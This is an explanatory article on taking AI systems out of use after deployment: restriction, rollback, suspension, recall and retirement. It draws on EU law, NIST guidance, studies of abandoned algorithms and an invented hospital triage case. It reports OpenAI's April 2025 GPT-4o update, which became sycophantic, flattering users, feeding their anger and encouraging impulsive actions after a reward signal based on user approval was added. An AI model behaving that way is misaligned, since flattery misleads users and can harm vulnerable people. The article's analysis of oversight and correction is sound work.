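# Decommissioning, rollback and withdrawal of AI systems after deployment

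## What it means to take an AI system out of use

Withdrawing an AI system means taking it wholly or partly out of use after deployment. Many withdrawals are routine, as when a supplier releases a new product and sets a closing date for the old one. Others follow the discovery of harm, a court ruling, a regulator's order or the loss of a supplier. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, in fields including hiring, health care, policing, education and benefits. By the time of writing, owners had dropped 24 of the 40, some within hours of the discovery of harm and others only after years. The researchers chose cases with a good public record, so the figures can't be used to estimate a withdrawal rate for AI systems in general, and the study doesn't cover quiet commercial replacements.

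### Models, systems and updates

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a letter or an X-ray, into an output, such as a score or a paragraph of text. Most current AI models do this by arithmetic with a large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to the ones they want. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model, so withdrawing it depends largely on who has the file.

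People rarely use a model on its own. A company builds a system around it, with a screen, a database, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and rules for acting on the output, such as the score above which a nurse gets an alert. A system that uses a language model usually also has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language. The company places it before each user's message, and the user normally does not see it. Other software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets an answer. Some systems have no learned weights. Johnson and colleagues count hand-written rules as algorithms, and an agency that wants to stop using such rules faces many of the same problems.

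An update is a change to any of these parts. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and restore the old one just as quickly if it kept the text. New weights replace the whole weights file. The two kinds of update can look alike to customers, who see only that the product behaves differently. To undo an update, the company needs to know which part changed and have a working copy of the previous version.

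### Ways of taking a system out of use

An invented case shows the options. A company called Larkfield sells hospitals a program that reads referral letters from family doctors and marks each one urgent, soon or routine. One hospital, St Anne's, receives 400 letters a day and uses the internet to access the program, which runs on Larkfield's computers. Eleven other hospitals run copies on their own servers. In March Larkfield issues an update, and within two weeks nurses notice that the program is marking too many letters about patients over 80 as routine.

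| Measure | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Leaves the system running but limits who may use it, how much, or for what | Nurses at St Anne's sort the letters of patients over 80 themselves, and the program sorts the rest |
| Rollback | Replaces the current version with an earlier one | Larkfield puts February's version back |
| Suspension | Switches the system off, with the possibility of switching it on again | February's version turns out to have a milder form of the fault, and St Anne's stops using the program until Larkfield repairs it |
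| Recall | Gets back, or disables, copies already in customers' hands | Larkfield has the eleven other hospitals disable the copies on their servers |
| Retirement | Ends the service permanently, on a planned date, often because a newer version exists | Two years later Larkfield announces a successor and closes the old program in December |
| Decommissioning | Covers the whole job of ending the system, including its data, records, users and unsettled claims | St Anne's moves its staff to the successor, stores the old scores, looks for patients whom the program misjudged, and answers their complaints |

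Restriction and rollback keep some machine sorting going, but a suspension needs a fallback, which is the person, procedure or older system that does the job when the AI is off. At St Anne's the fallback is the nurses, who sorted every letter by hand before the hospital bought the program. If the hospital has since cut those posts, it may need weeks to find staff for a suspension that takes a minute to order. A suspension also needs conditions for switching the system on again. Without them, it can become a retirement that nobody has planned for, with no arrangements for the records and no notice to users.

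Rolling back a bad update restores an older version that has faults of its own, as Larkfield finds. Rollback also doesn't correct decisions already made. A patient whom the program wrongly marked as routine in March stays at the back of the queue in April, whichever version is running, until someone rechecks the letters.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives such leftovers a name and sorts them into six kinds: lost trust, responsibility that nobody has taken on, lost skills, contaminated records, routines that still assume the system's outputs, and unrepaired harm to particular people. Frimpong pairs each kind with a question that an auditor could answer from evidence, such as whether staff could do the old task competently today, whether current records still contain labels that the withdrawn system produced, or whether the institution can name the person responsible for putting things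 right.

The evidence for the six kinds of problem is uneven. For the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for flagging childcare-benefit fraud, Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry and 2021 government reports that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payment. There is no such record for Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, and Frimpong concedes that any lasting effect on the company's recruiters is an inference. The list works best as a checklist and does not show how often each problem occurs.

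### Who holds the running copy

Which of these measures an organisation can actually carry out depends on whose computers the model runs on.

St Anne's uses a hosted model, one that runs on computers its provider controls. The provider, here Larkfield, is the organisation that makes an AI system, and the deployer, here the hospital, uses it in its own work. Larkfield can restrict the program, roll it back or switch it off for every hosted customer at once, without any action by the hospital. The hospital can stop sending letters at any time, but it cannot keep February's version if Larkfield deletes it, and it has no say over the date unless its contract gives it one.

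The chain is often longer than this. Larkfield may have no model of its own and instead send each letter through an API to a much larger company's model. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a firm in Larkfield's position as a "downstream provider". When the larger company retires its model, Larkfield has to rebuild or close its product, and this affects a hospital that never dealt with the larger company.

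The eleven other hospitals have installed copies. Unless Larkfield built in a way to disable them remotely, it has to write to each hospital, and each hospital's technicians have to act. Some hospitals will have skipped updates, including the March version, so Larkfield must first find out which version each one is running. Unlike St Anne's, these hospitals may be able to keep using the program after Larkfield retires it, if their licences allow, but without repairs.

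If Larkfield had instead published the weights for anyone to download, it could take down the page, post a warning and release a corrected version, but it could not take back the copies, and it might not know who had them. Some people would have altered the model and passed it on under another name. Each holder could still stop running its own copy, so full withdrawal would depend on thousands of separate decisions. Publishers of open weights have to consider this limit before release. The same limit protects people who rely on the model, because no company can shut it off for them.

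Contracts and laws apply to all three arrangements. A licence or a court order may require a hospital to switch off its copy, but someone with access to the machine still has to do it.

### Dependent users and affected persons

Johnson and colleagues use the phrase "impacted communities" for everyone whom an algorithm affects, including its direct consumers and the people subject to its decisions. When discussing withdrawal, it is useful to distinguish these two groups, though they can overlap. A dependent user is a person or business whose work, care or daily life relies on the system continuing to run. An affected person is someone the system helped make a decision about, who may never have used it or known it existed.

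At St Anne's the nurses and booking clerks are dependent users, and the patients are affected persons. A suspension in March helps patients over 80, whose letters the nurses now read properly. It also gives the nurses more than thirteen hours of extra work a day, at two minutes for each of 400 letters. If the hospital has too few nurses, the letters pile up, and a patient of 50 with signs of cancer, whom the program would have marked urgent within a minute, may wait until Thursday. Affected persons therefore do not all gain from the same measure. A restriction that covers only the over-80s may serve them better than a full suspension, if the fault is confined to that age group.

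In Arkansas, the call to switch off an algorithm came from people subject to its decisions. Johnson and colleagues recount that the state introduced the algorithm to set how many hours of home care people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and many lost a significant share of their hours. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. The state could not explain why that person's hours had fallen. Officials resisted, and the state stopped using the algorithm only three years later, after a state court had invalidated it.

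The two groups also differ in how soon they complain. Users who depend on a system complain as soon as it is shut down. People affected by its decisions may never learn that a program was involved, and so have no reason to complain about it while it runs. An organisation that relies on complaints to decide which systems to withdraw will tend to keep harmful ones too long.

### "Recall" and "withdrawal" in EU law

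In ordinary speech, withdrawal can mean almost any of the measures above, but the EU AI Act uses the word more narrowly. Under *Article 3*, withdrawal means a step meant to keep a system that is still "in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market", so it concerns copies that have not yet reached a customer. A recall deals with a system that deployers already have, and it can take the form of a return to the provider, "taking out of service" or "disabling the use". Larkfield would be withdrawing its program in the legal sense if it stopped selling it to new hospitals, and recalling it if it cut off St Anne's and had the other eleven disable their copies. A company that assures a European regulator it has "withdrawn" a system has therefore promised much less than an ordinary reader would suppose. The difference matters most when an authority orders a withdrawal or a recall.

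The definition of recall refers to deployers, a term that Article 3 defines to exclude anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. On a literal reading, a chatbot used only for personal purposes has no deployers among its users, so the definition fits it poorly. The article does not define rollback, suspension, retirement or decommissioning. It does define "substantial modification", which can include an update. This is roughly a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

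EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, revising the definition of "safety component" and adding definitions for smaller firms. They explained these changes in the recitals, which are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They left the definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" unchanged, so both still match the older text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

### What NIST asks of organisations

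The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI (*Executive Summary*, 2023). Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The provisions on taking a system out of use mention none of these. NIST now lists the framework on *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page whose title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

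The framework's central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim at. Three of them mention decommissioning or deactivation. GOVERN 1.7 asks for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, "in a manner that does not increase risks" or make the organisation less trustworthy. MANAGE 2.4 asks for working mechanisms and clearly assigned responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. MANAGE 4.1 includes decommissioning in what a monitoring plan should cover. At least for the core text, this count supports Frimpong's complaint that governance frameworks concentrate on development and deployment and leave withdrawal less defined.

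NIST's companion Playbook warns, under GOVERN 1.7, that careless deletion can itself raise an organisation's risk, since a regulator may require the records or investigators may later need the model. A decommissioning policy should therefore cover users' and communities' concerns, business continuity, the systems that feed the AI or draw on it, data retention, possible investigations, and the move to a replacement. It should also specify where and for how long to keep the old model and whatever people would need to understand it or run it again, including usernames and passwords. The Playbook suggests recording who receives a concern about the system and whether that person has "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI".

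NIST's guidance on MANAGE 2.4 describes when to bypass or switch off all or part of a system. Reasons include the end of its planned life, a risk above the level the organisation tolerates, and a danger that nobody can reduce in time. Removal may be temporary or permanent. The organisation should set its thresholds beforehand, keep a backup ready, trace the effects on connected systems, preserve the evidence, look for the root cause, and write down what a repaired system must achieve before it returns. NIST leaves the thresholds and storage periods to each organisation. To follow this advice, St Anne's would have needed to write down before the March update how many misjudged letters should trigger a stop, who could order one on a Saturday night, and which nurses would take over the sorting.

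## Deciding whether to withdraw a system

Few organisations have any of this in writing. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, surveyed 28 people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. Most reported no set procedure for deciding whether a project should go ahead or stop, and one saw a need for "a centralized AI strategy for the organization". In the publicly documented cases, owners have mostly decided to withdraw systems under outside pressure, which has taken from a day to several years to work.

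### From discovery to decision

Johnson and colleagues gathered their cases from research articles, three public databases of AI incidents, conversations with experts and activists, and web searches aimed at countries outside the United States and Europe. They stopped at 40 cases, when new ones no longer produced new themes. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. They counted a system as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, is among the 24 abandoned systems because the Los Angeles police dropped it, although its maker kept selling it to other cities.

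The timelines in the study showed six recurring phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh's trial of crime-forecasting software went through most of them. The city began the trial with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017 without telling the public. The researchers published an evaluation in October 2018 (discovery). Students at the university then filed records requests (diagnosis) and learned that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the students held teach-ins and collected 3,600 signatures (dissemination), and the city stated that the pilot had ended. That September the council permanently banned predictive policing. The death phase covers what follows such a decision, including any attempt to remedy past harm. Most owners in the study did not review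 old decisions.

The phases can repeat or be skipped. Many owners tried to repair a system before abandoning it, and some began by attacking the critic. Private conversations tended to produce no results. When a complaint that Zoom's virtual backgrounds failed on darker skin went viral, the company invited the complainant to a call. He left the call believing that Zoom was serious about a fix, but the public never learned what the company had promised.

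In most cases of abandonment, the owner chose to stop. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it always took much longer, often several years. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's algorithm for setting disability-care budgets worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. The comparison is a little unfair to the courts, since a case usually reaches a judge only after the owner has refused to stop. Few of the owners who chose to stop gave a public explanation. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some of them, which press reports and public records would rarely show.

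### Why some withdrawals take days and others years

The researchers attribute the difference in speed to seven factors. They inferred these from the timelines and did not measure them, so it is not known how much each one contributed.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments and companies use to make decisions about other people. Users can see a program misbehave and stop using it, which the subjects of a decision often cannot do. Public notice helps because it lets people see a system's faults. Missouri published a planned home-care algorithm for comment, and legal-aid groups worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients. Before the state put the algorithm into use, outside researchers found that it would cut care severely for many people. Critics also need a way to test a system. Jordan's government refuses to release the poverty indicators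 behind its cash-assistance algorithm, which was still running when the study appeared. Press coverage and viral posts also sped up withdrawal decisions.

The other three factors are how much the owner depends on the system, what the system is for, and the law. Owners dropped stand-alone chatbots easily, but when courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. If an agency bought an algorithm to cut spending, proof that it cuts spending will not persuade the agency to stop, so critics have to contest the aim itself. A council can ban a type of algorithm much faster than a court can rule on one under older statutes, and a vendor may lose nothing when its customer loses in court. After the Arkansas ruling, for example, the state paid the whole settlement.

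The algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 is an exception to the pattern. Students were its subjects, not its users, and university places depended on the grades, yet the exam boards withdrew the grades about a week after releasing them. Every student had received their results at the same time and knew that an algorithm had been used to set them. This suggests that people who don't use a system can still force a quick decision if they know how it has affected them.

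Johnson and colleagues warn that their six phases may not fit newer generative systems. Two consumer features that companies withdrew in the summer of 2026 followed the sequence closely, but much faster.

On 7 July Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its chatbot. Veiga (2026), in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool that automatically accessed*, reported that the tool could automatically use photos from any public Instagram account as reference material unless the account holder opted out. Users posted instructions for opting out, and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Three days after the launch, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool preps Muse Image for advertisers*, Meta updated its original announcement to say that the option to tag a public account and use its photos was "no longer available". Meta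 kept the rest of Muse Image and still planned to open it to advertisers within weeks.

Google was even faster, removing a Google Earth feature the day after releasing it on 30 July, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). The feature let users generate AI pictures on top of satellite imagery. Researchers who use Google Earth to check wartime images objected that it would produce convincing fakes. Google first pointed to its invisible watermarks and its policy against misinformation. Reporters at the news agency AFP then used the feature to fabricate an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia. Google said that it was "rolling back" the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails", so this was a suspension in the sense used here. Its statement included no date for the feature's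 return and no test that the new guardrails would have to pass.

Both companies controlled the running copy, and nobody had yet had time to build their work around either feature, so both features were easy to withdraw. The companies' speed is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a product that people had relied on for years. AFP's reporters found the fault in a day by typing obvious requests, and Google could have done the same before launch.

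Oregon was slow to withdraw its child-welfare screening tool, which predicts the risk of child maltreatment. The state's Department of Human Services had been piloting the tool for four years when the Associated Press published a story about such systems in April 2022. Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about racial bias in the tool, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using it. The department was able to decide quickly once pressed, but nobody with enough influence had pressed it during the previous four years.

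### The reasons owners give

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers, at the Data Justice Lab, found these cases by asking experts for examples and searching the press and government documents. Only 31 of the systems had gone beyond a pilot into use. Nine were stopped after a trial and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

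The most common reason was doubt within government about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to 13, and a critical government review to 12. These categories overlap, and each system had more than two reasons on average. Of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use (a different set from the 31 decisions above), 17 involved critical press coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge.

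Many of these systems were cancelled because they didn't work, which an agency can check without waiting for a journalist or a lawsuit. This suggests that many of the cancellations could have come sooner. Ineffectiveness may also be the easiest reason to admit to. Chappidi and Singh describe a similar case at Stanford University, which abandoned its language model Alpaca after critics raised concerns about misinformation, but whose spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

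Chappidi and Singh sorted reasons for abandonment into six categories. They applied these categories to 91 abandoned systems, which they found among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and to 12 projects that practitioners in their survey said their organisations had dropped.

| Reason for abandonment | 91 public incidents | 12 projects in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
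| Feedback or resistance from users, staff or the public | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| The organisation's priorities and internal dynamics | 3–10 | 8 |
| Shortage of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

Some categories have ranges because the paper gives two different counts for them. The difference between the columns is too large for this to matter, but much of it comes from how the researchers found the cases. People add a system to an incident database because it has caused harm or controversy, so ethical concerns are almost certain to appear. Most of the projects in the survey never reached users, and the public cannot object to a project it has not heard of. Neither sample is good evidence about companies that quietly switch off working products. Johnson and colleagues searched the same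 incident database, so the studies do not independently support each other.

Chappidi and Singh had to discard many apparent withdrawals because the system had come back. Uber, for instance, suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, then continued operations in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video-surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to revive a project once staff had more time. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reviving an abandoned system.

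### Suspend at once, or investigate with the system on

An owner who hears of a possible fault rarely knows at first whether it is real, and must choose between suspending the system at once and leaving it on during the investigation. A short calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *h* the net harm per day if it is, *b* the net benefit per day if it is not, *d* the number of days the investigation will take, and *S* the one-off loss from switching off, such as the work of notifying users and restarting the system. Net harm and benefit are measured against the fallback, so *b* is small if the nurses at St Anne's sort letters almost as well as the program does.

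Leaving the system on for *d* days brings an expected harm of *d·p·h* and an expected benefit of *d·(1 − p)·b*. Suspension avoids the harm, gives up the benefit and costs *S*. The owner should therefore suspend when

*d*[*p·h* − (1 − *p*)·*b*] > *S*

Suppose a faulty system would cause 90,000 euros of harm a day, a sound one brings 10,000 euros of benefit a day, the chance of a fault is 0.2 and the investigation will take five days. If the system stays on, the expected harm is 18,000 euros a day and the expected benefit is 8,000. That is an expected net loss of 10,000 euros a day, or 50,000 over the five days, so suspension is worthwhile if switching the system off costs less than 50,000 euros.

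If there is no switching cost, the break-even probability of a fault is *b*/(*h* + *b*), which is 0.1 with these numbers. The owner should suspend the system above that probability, even if it is probably fine. A switching cost raises the threshold to (*b* + *S*/*d*)/(*h* + *b*), which falls as the investigation gets longer. If *S* is 50,000, the owner should suspend above a probability of 0.6 if the investigation will take one day, 0.2 if it will take five, and 0.11 if it will take fifty. A long investigation is therefore a reason to suspend early, although owners may be tempted to wait.

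Restricting a system can be better than either suspending it fully or leaving it running. If letters about patients over 80 account for nine-tenths of the possible harm at St Anne's but only one-tenth of the benefit, taking only those letters away from the program avoids an expected harm of 16,200 a day and gives up an expected benefit of 800. Over five days, the restriction gains 77,000 and a full suspension gains 50,000, before any switching costs.

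The calculation assumes that investigators can work as quickly with the system off as with it on. They often can, for example by running the program on incoming letters without letting anyone act on the results. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but the owner should revise *p* and recalculate as evidence comes in.

### Harms and interests that the rule leaves out

Some harms have no sensible price. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. No amount of daily benefit would have made it lawful, so a breach of that kind has to rule out using the system, whatever the formula gives. In other cases the owner can use the formula to work out how large the harm would have to be to justify suspension. With *p* at 0.2, *b* at 10,000 and no switching cost,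 the threshold is 40,000 a day. A hospital board that cannot agree on the price of a missed cancer may still agree that the harm exceeds this threshold.

The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A loss of 90,000 euros could mean nine euros each for 10,000 people, or one family losing its home. At St Anne's, younger patients might benefit from quick sorting while patients over 80 wait too long, and a favourable total would hide this. An owner can do the sum separately for each group and limit the harm that any one group may bear, but choosing that limit requires a moral judgement.

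The most serious gap in practice is that the owner often gets the benefit while other people bear the harm. Suppose an owner receives all of *b* but bears only a tenth of *h*, through complaints and lost business. In the example above, with no switching cost, the owner's break-even point rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. An owner that estimates honestly but considers only its own interests would then keep the system on despite a 50% chance that it is doing serious damage. A vendor that bears none of the harm has no reason of its own to stop unless the harm is certain.

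This may explain much of what Johnson and colleagues saw. When a consumer product harms its own users, the company can lose customers, so it bears more of *h*. A newspaper story or a senator's questions can have the same effect on an agency that had borne little of the harm, as seems to have happened in Oregon. The owner usually estimates *p* as well, and has a motive to set it low. Two days before an American eating-disorder charity announced the closure of its chatbot, one of its executives publicly accused a critic of the chatbot of lying.

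### Who should be able to stop it, and when

The power to suspend a system should therefore belong both to the manager who answers for its revenue or savings and to someone who sees its effects and is on duty whenever it runs. At St Anne's that could be the senior nurse on each shift. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, practitioners described five projects that went ahead even though they thought their organisations should have dropped them. One practitioner had warned a client about fabricated answers, but the client still "favored an AI-integrated solution first". People who see such problems need the authority to stop a system, or direct contact with someone who has it.

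One person should be able to suspend a system, but restarting it should take more than one. If a nurse suspends it by mistake, the hospital has to switch to its fallback and goes without the system's benefits until someone reviews the decision, perhaps the next morning. But if the nurse is right and has no authority to suspend it, the harm continues every day until a meeting is held. Restarting is less urgent and should need the agreement of someone who can check the repair and does not profit from the system. This arrangement suits a hospital with a working fallback. If switching the system off would put patients in danger, the nurse should be able to restrict it, but a full suspension should need a second opinion.

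The provider also needs someone with this authority, because Larkfield receives complaints from twelve hospitals and may notice a pattern that looks like bad luck in any one of them. Patients need some influence before they have to go to a newspaper or a court. A patient representative with the right to demand an investigation and get an answer by a deadline would give them that.

An organisation can write down many triggers in advance, using the suspend-or-investigate rule to set the numbers. Suppose St Anne's believes that each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and after each one a nurse rereads 20 letters about patients over 80 that the program marked as routine. Normally 5% of such letters deserve a higher priority, but 20% would if there were a serious fault. Finding three misjudged letters among the 20 would raise the chance of a serious fault to about 7%, and finding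 four would raise it to about 25%. With the threshold at 10%, the written rule should be to suspend the program at four misjudged letters.

A sound update would trigger that rule less than 2% of the time. A faulty one would trigger it only about 59% of the time, so the hospital would need to repeat the check or read more letters. These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate its own from past letters before installing an update. If the switching cost were substantial, the threshold would be higher, and four misjudged letters might not be enough.

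A court ruling against the system, a failure of the monitoring that would reveal an error, or a single case of a named grave harm can also trigger a suspension without any calculation. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason for cancellation that Redden and colleagues recorded, and an agency could address them with a deadline, requiring that a pilot end on a set date unless the evidence by then shows that it works. The agency would then have to actively decide to continue a pilot like Oregon's into its second year.

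Students in Pittsburgh objected to predictive policing itself. No error rate would have stopped the trial there. More accurate forecasts would not have answered the students' objection, and might have strengthened it. In disputes like this, an organisation can tell the public about the system before it starts and set a date for people outside the project to decide whether it should exist.

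## Rolling back a hosted model

A provider rolling back a hosted model has to detect the fault, confirm its cause, limit the harm with a quick partial fix, choose a version to return to, move users to it, check that the fault has gone, and tell people what happened. OpenAI did all of this between 24 April and 2 May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was excessively agreeable, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. It endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday that took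 about 24 hours.

### Why testing did not stop the update

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

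Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. These covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mainly checked whether the model helped malicious users or gave bad answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

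The A/B test and the training both relied on users' immediate approval, so a version trained to win approval was likely to do well in the test. Adding more people to the test would not have fixed this weakness.

According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more damaging account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model, HH, too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, the testers had raised a concern before release but could not block the launch. OpenAI gave more weight to the user data, and later called this the wrong decision. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

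Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-access phase and fuller release notes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, shows that the company had begun measuring sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on its offline test, where lower is better, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The traffic results are more informative, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. Neither set of results shows whether a bad score would now stop a release that users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo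 with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Detecting and confirming a fault

Users noticed the GPT-4o fault quickly because it was obvious and affected the default model. A fault that affects only a small share of requests can last for weeks. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains three such faults that Anthropic had at once in August and September 2025, all in the software that runs its Claude models.

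From 5 August, Anthropic's systems mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

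The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls, which protect users, also slowed detection by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

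To confirm the cause of a problem quickly, a provider needs a dated log of every change, including routing and server changes that aren't usually considered new versions. Engineers can then compare complaints from before and after each change, and send the same requests through the old and new configurations.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected to the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small part of a program. Such tests might have helped, but they probably wouldn't have caught the third fault reliably, because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which other operations had run.

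### Applying a quick partial fix

OpenAI's quick fix was a new system prompt. The programmer Willison published both versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt, but the company later confirmed that its wording was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary measure. OpenAI notes that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

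A patch can also cause new problems. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 April 2026. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, and text between the model's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers tested removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April. A provider that writes a prompt in a hurry has far less time to test it, so it should watch the results closely.

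*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways of limiting a hosted model into five kinds. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but most of its list also applies to less serious faults.

| Kind of correction | Examples from 2023 | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restriction | Block certain users, or keep access only for approved ones | In late 2025 OpenAI planned age checks and a more restrictive model for teenagers |
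| Limit on frequency of access | Cap requests per hour, users or applications | Claude Code has usage limits, but Anthropic did not use them to contain its 2026 faults |
| Restriction of capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can process, or train it away from certain answers | OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025; Meta removed Instagram tagging from Muse Image in July 2026 |
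| Restriction of uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications or limit access to tools | OpenAI moved the other way in October 2025, planning to relax an older ban on erotic content for adults |
| Shutdown | Remove a model from the market, cut its power or destroy it | OpenAI removed the April 2025 version of GPT-4o |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported the plans for teenagers and erotic content. Further training is slower than a new prompt but can do more. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and said the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

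### Choosing the version to return to

Rolling back to the version immediately before the faulty one may restore a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI, for example, returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted the restored model's system prompt.

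HH was the default for only a few days, whereas GG had already been in use for about a month before OpenAI restored it. A mild fault that lasts for months can harm more people than a severe one that lasts for days. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how much any one version contributed, but they are a reason for providers to test several stored versions for a newly discovered fault before choosing one. OpenAI's release process had no test for the new fault that weekend.

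An older version can also be unsafe because something around it has changed. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had this problem in 2012 with a trading program that did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In 2003 the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, but engineers moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one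 server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

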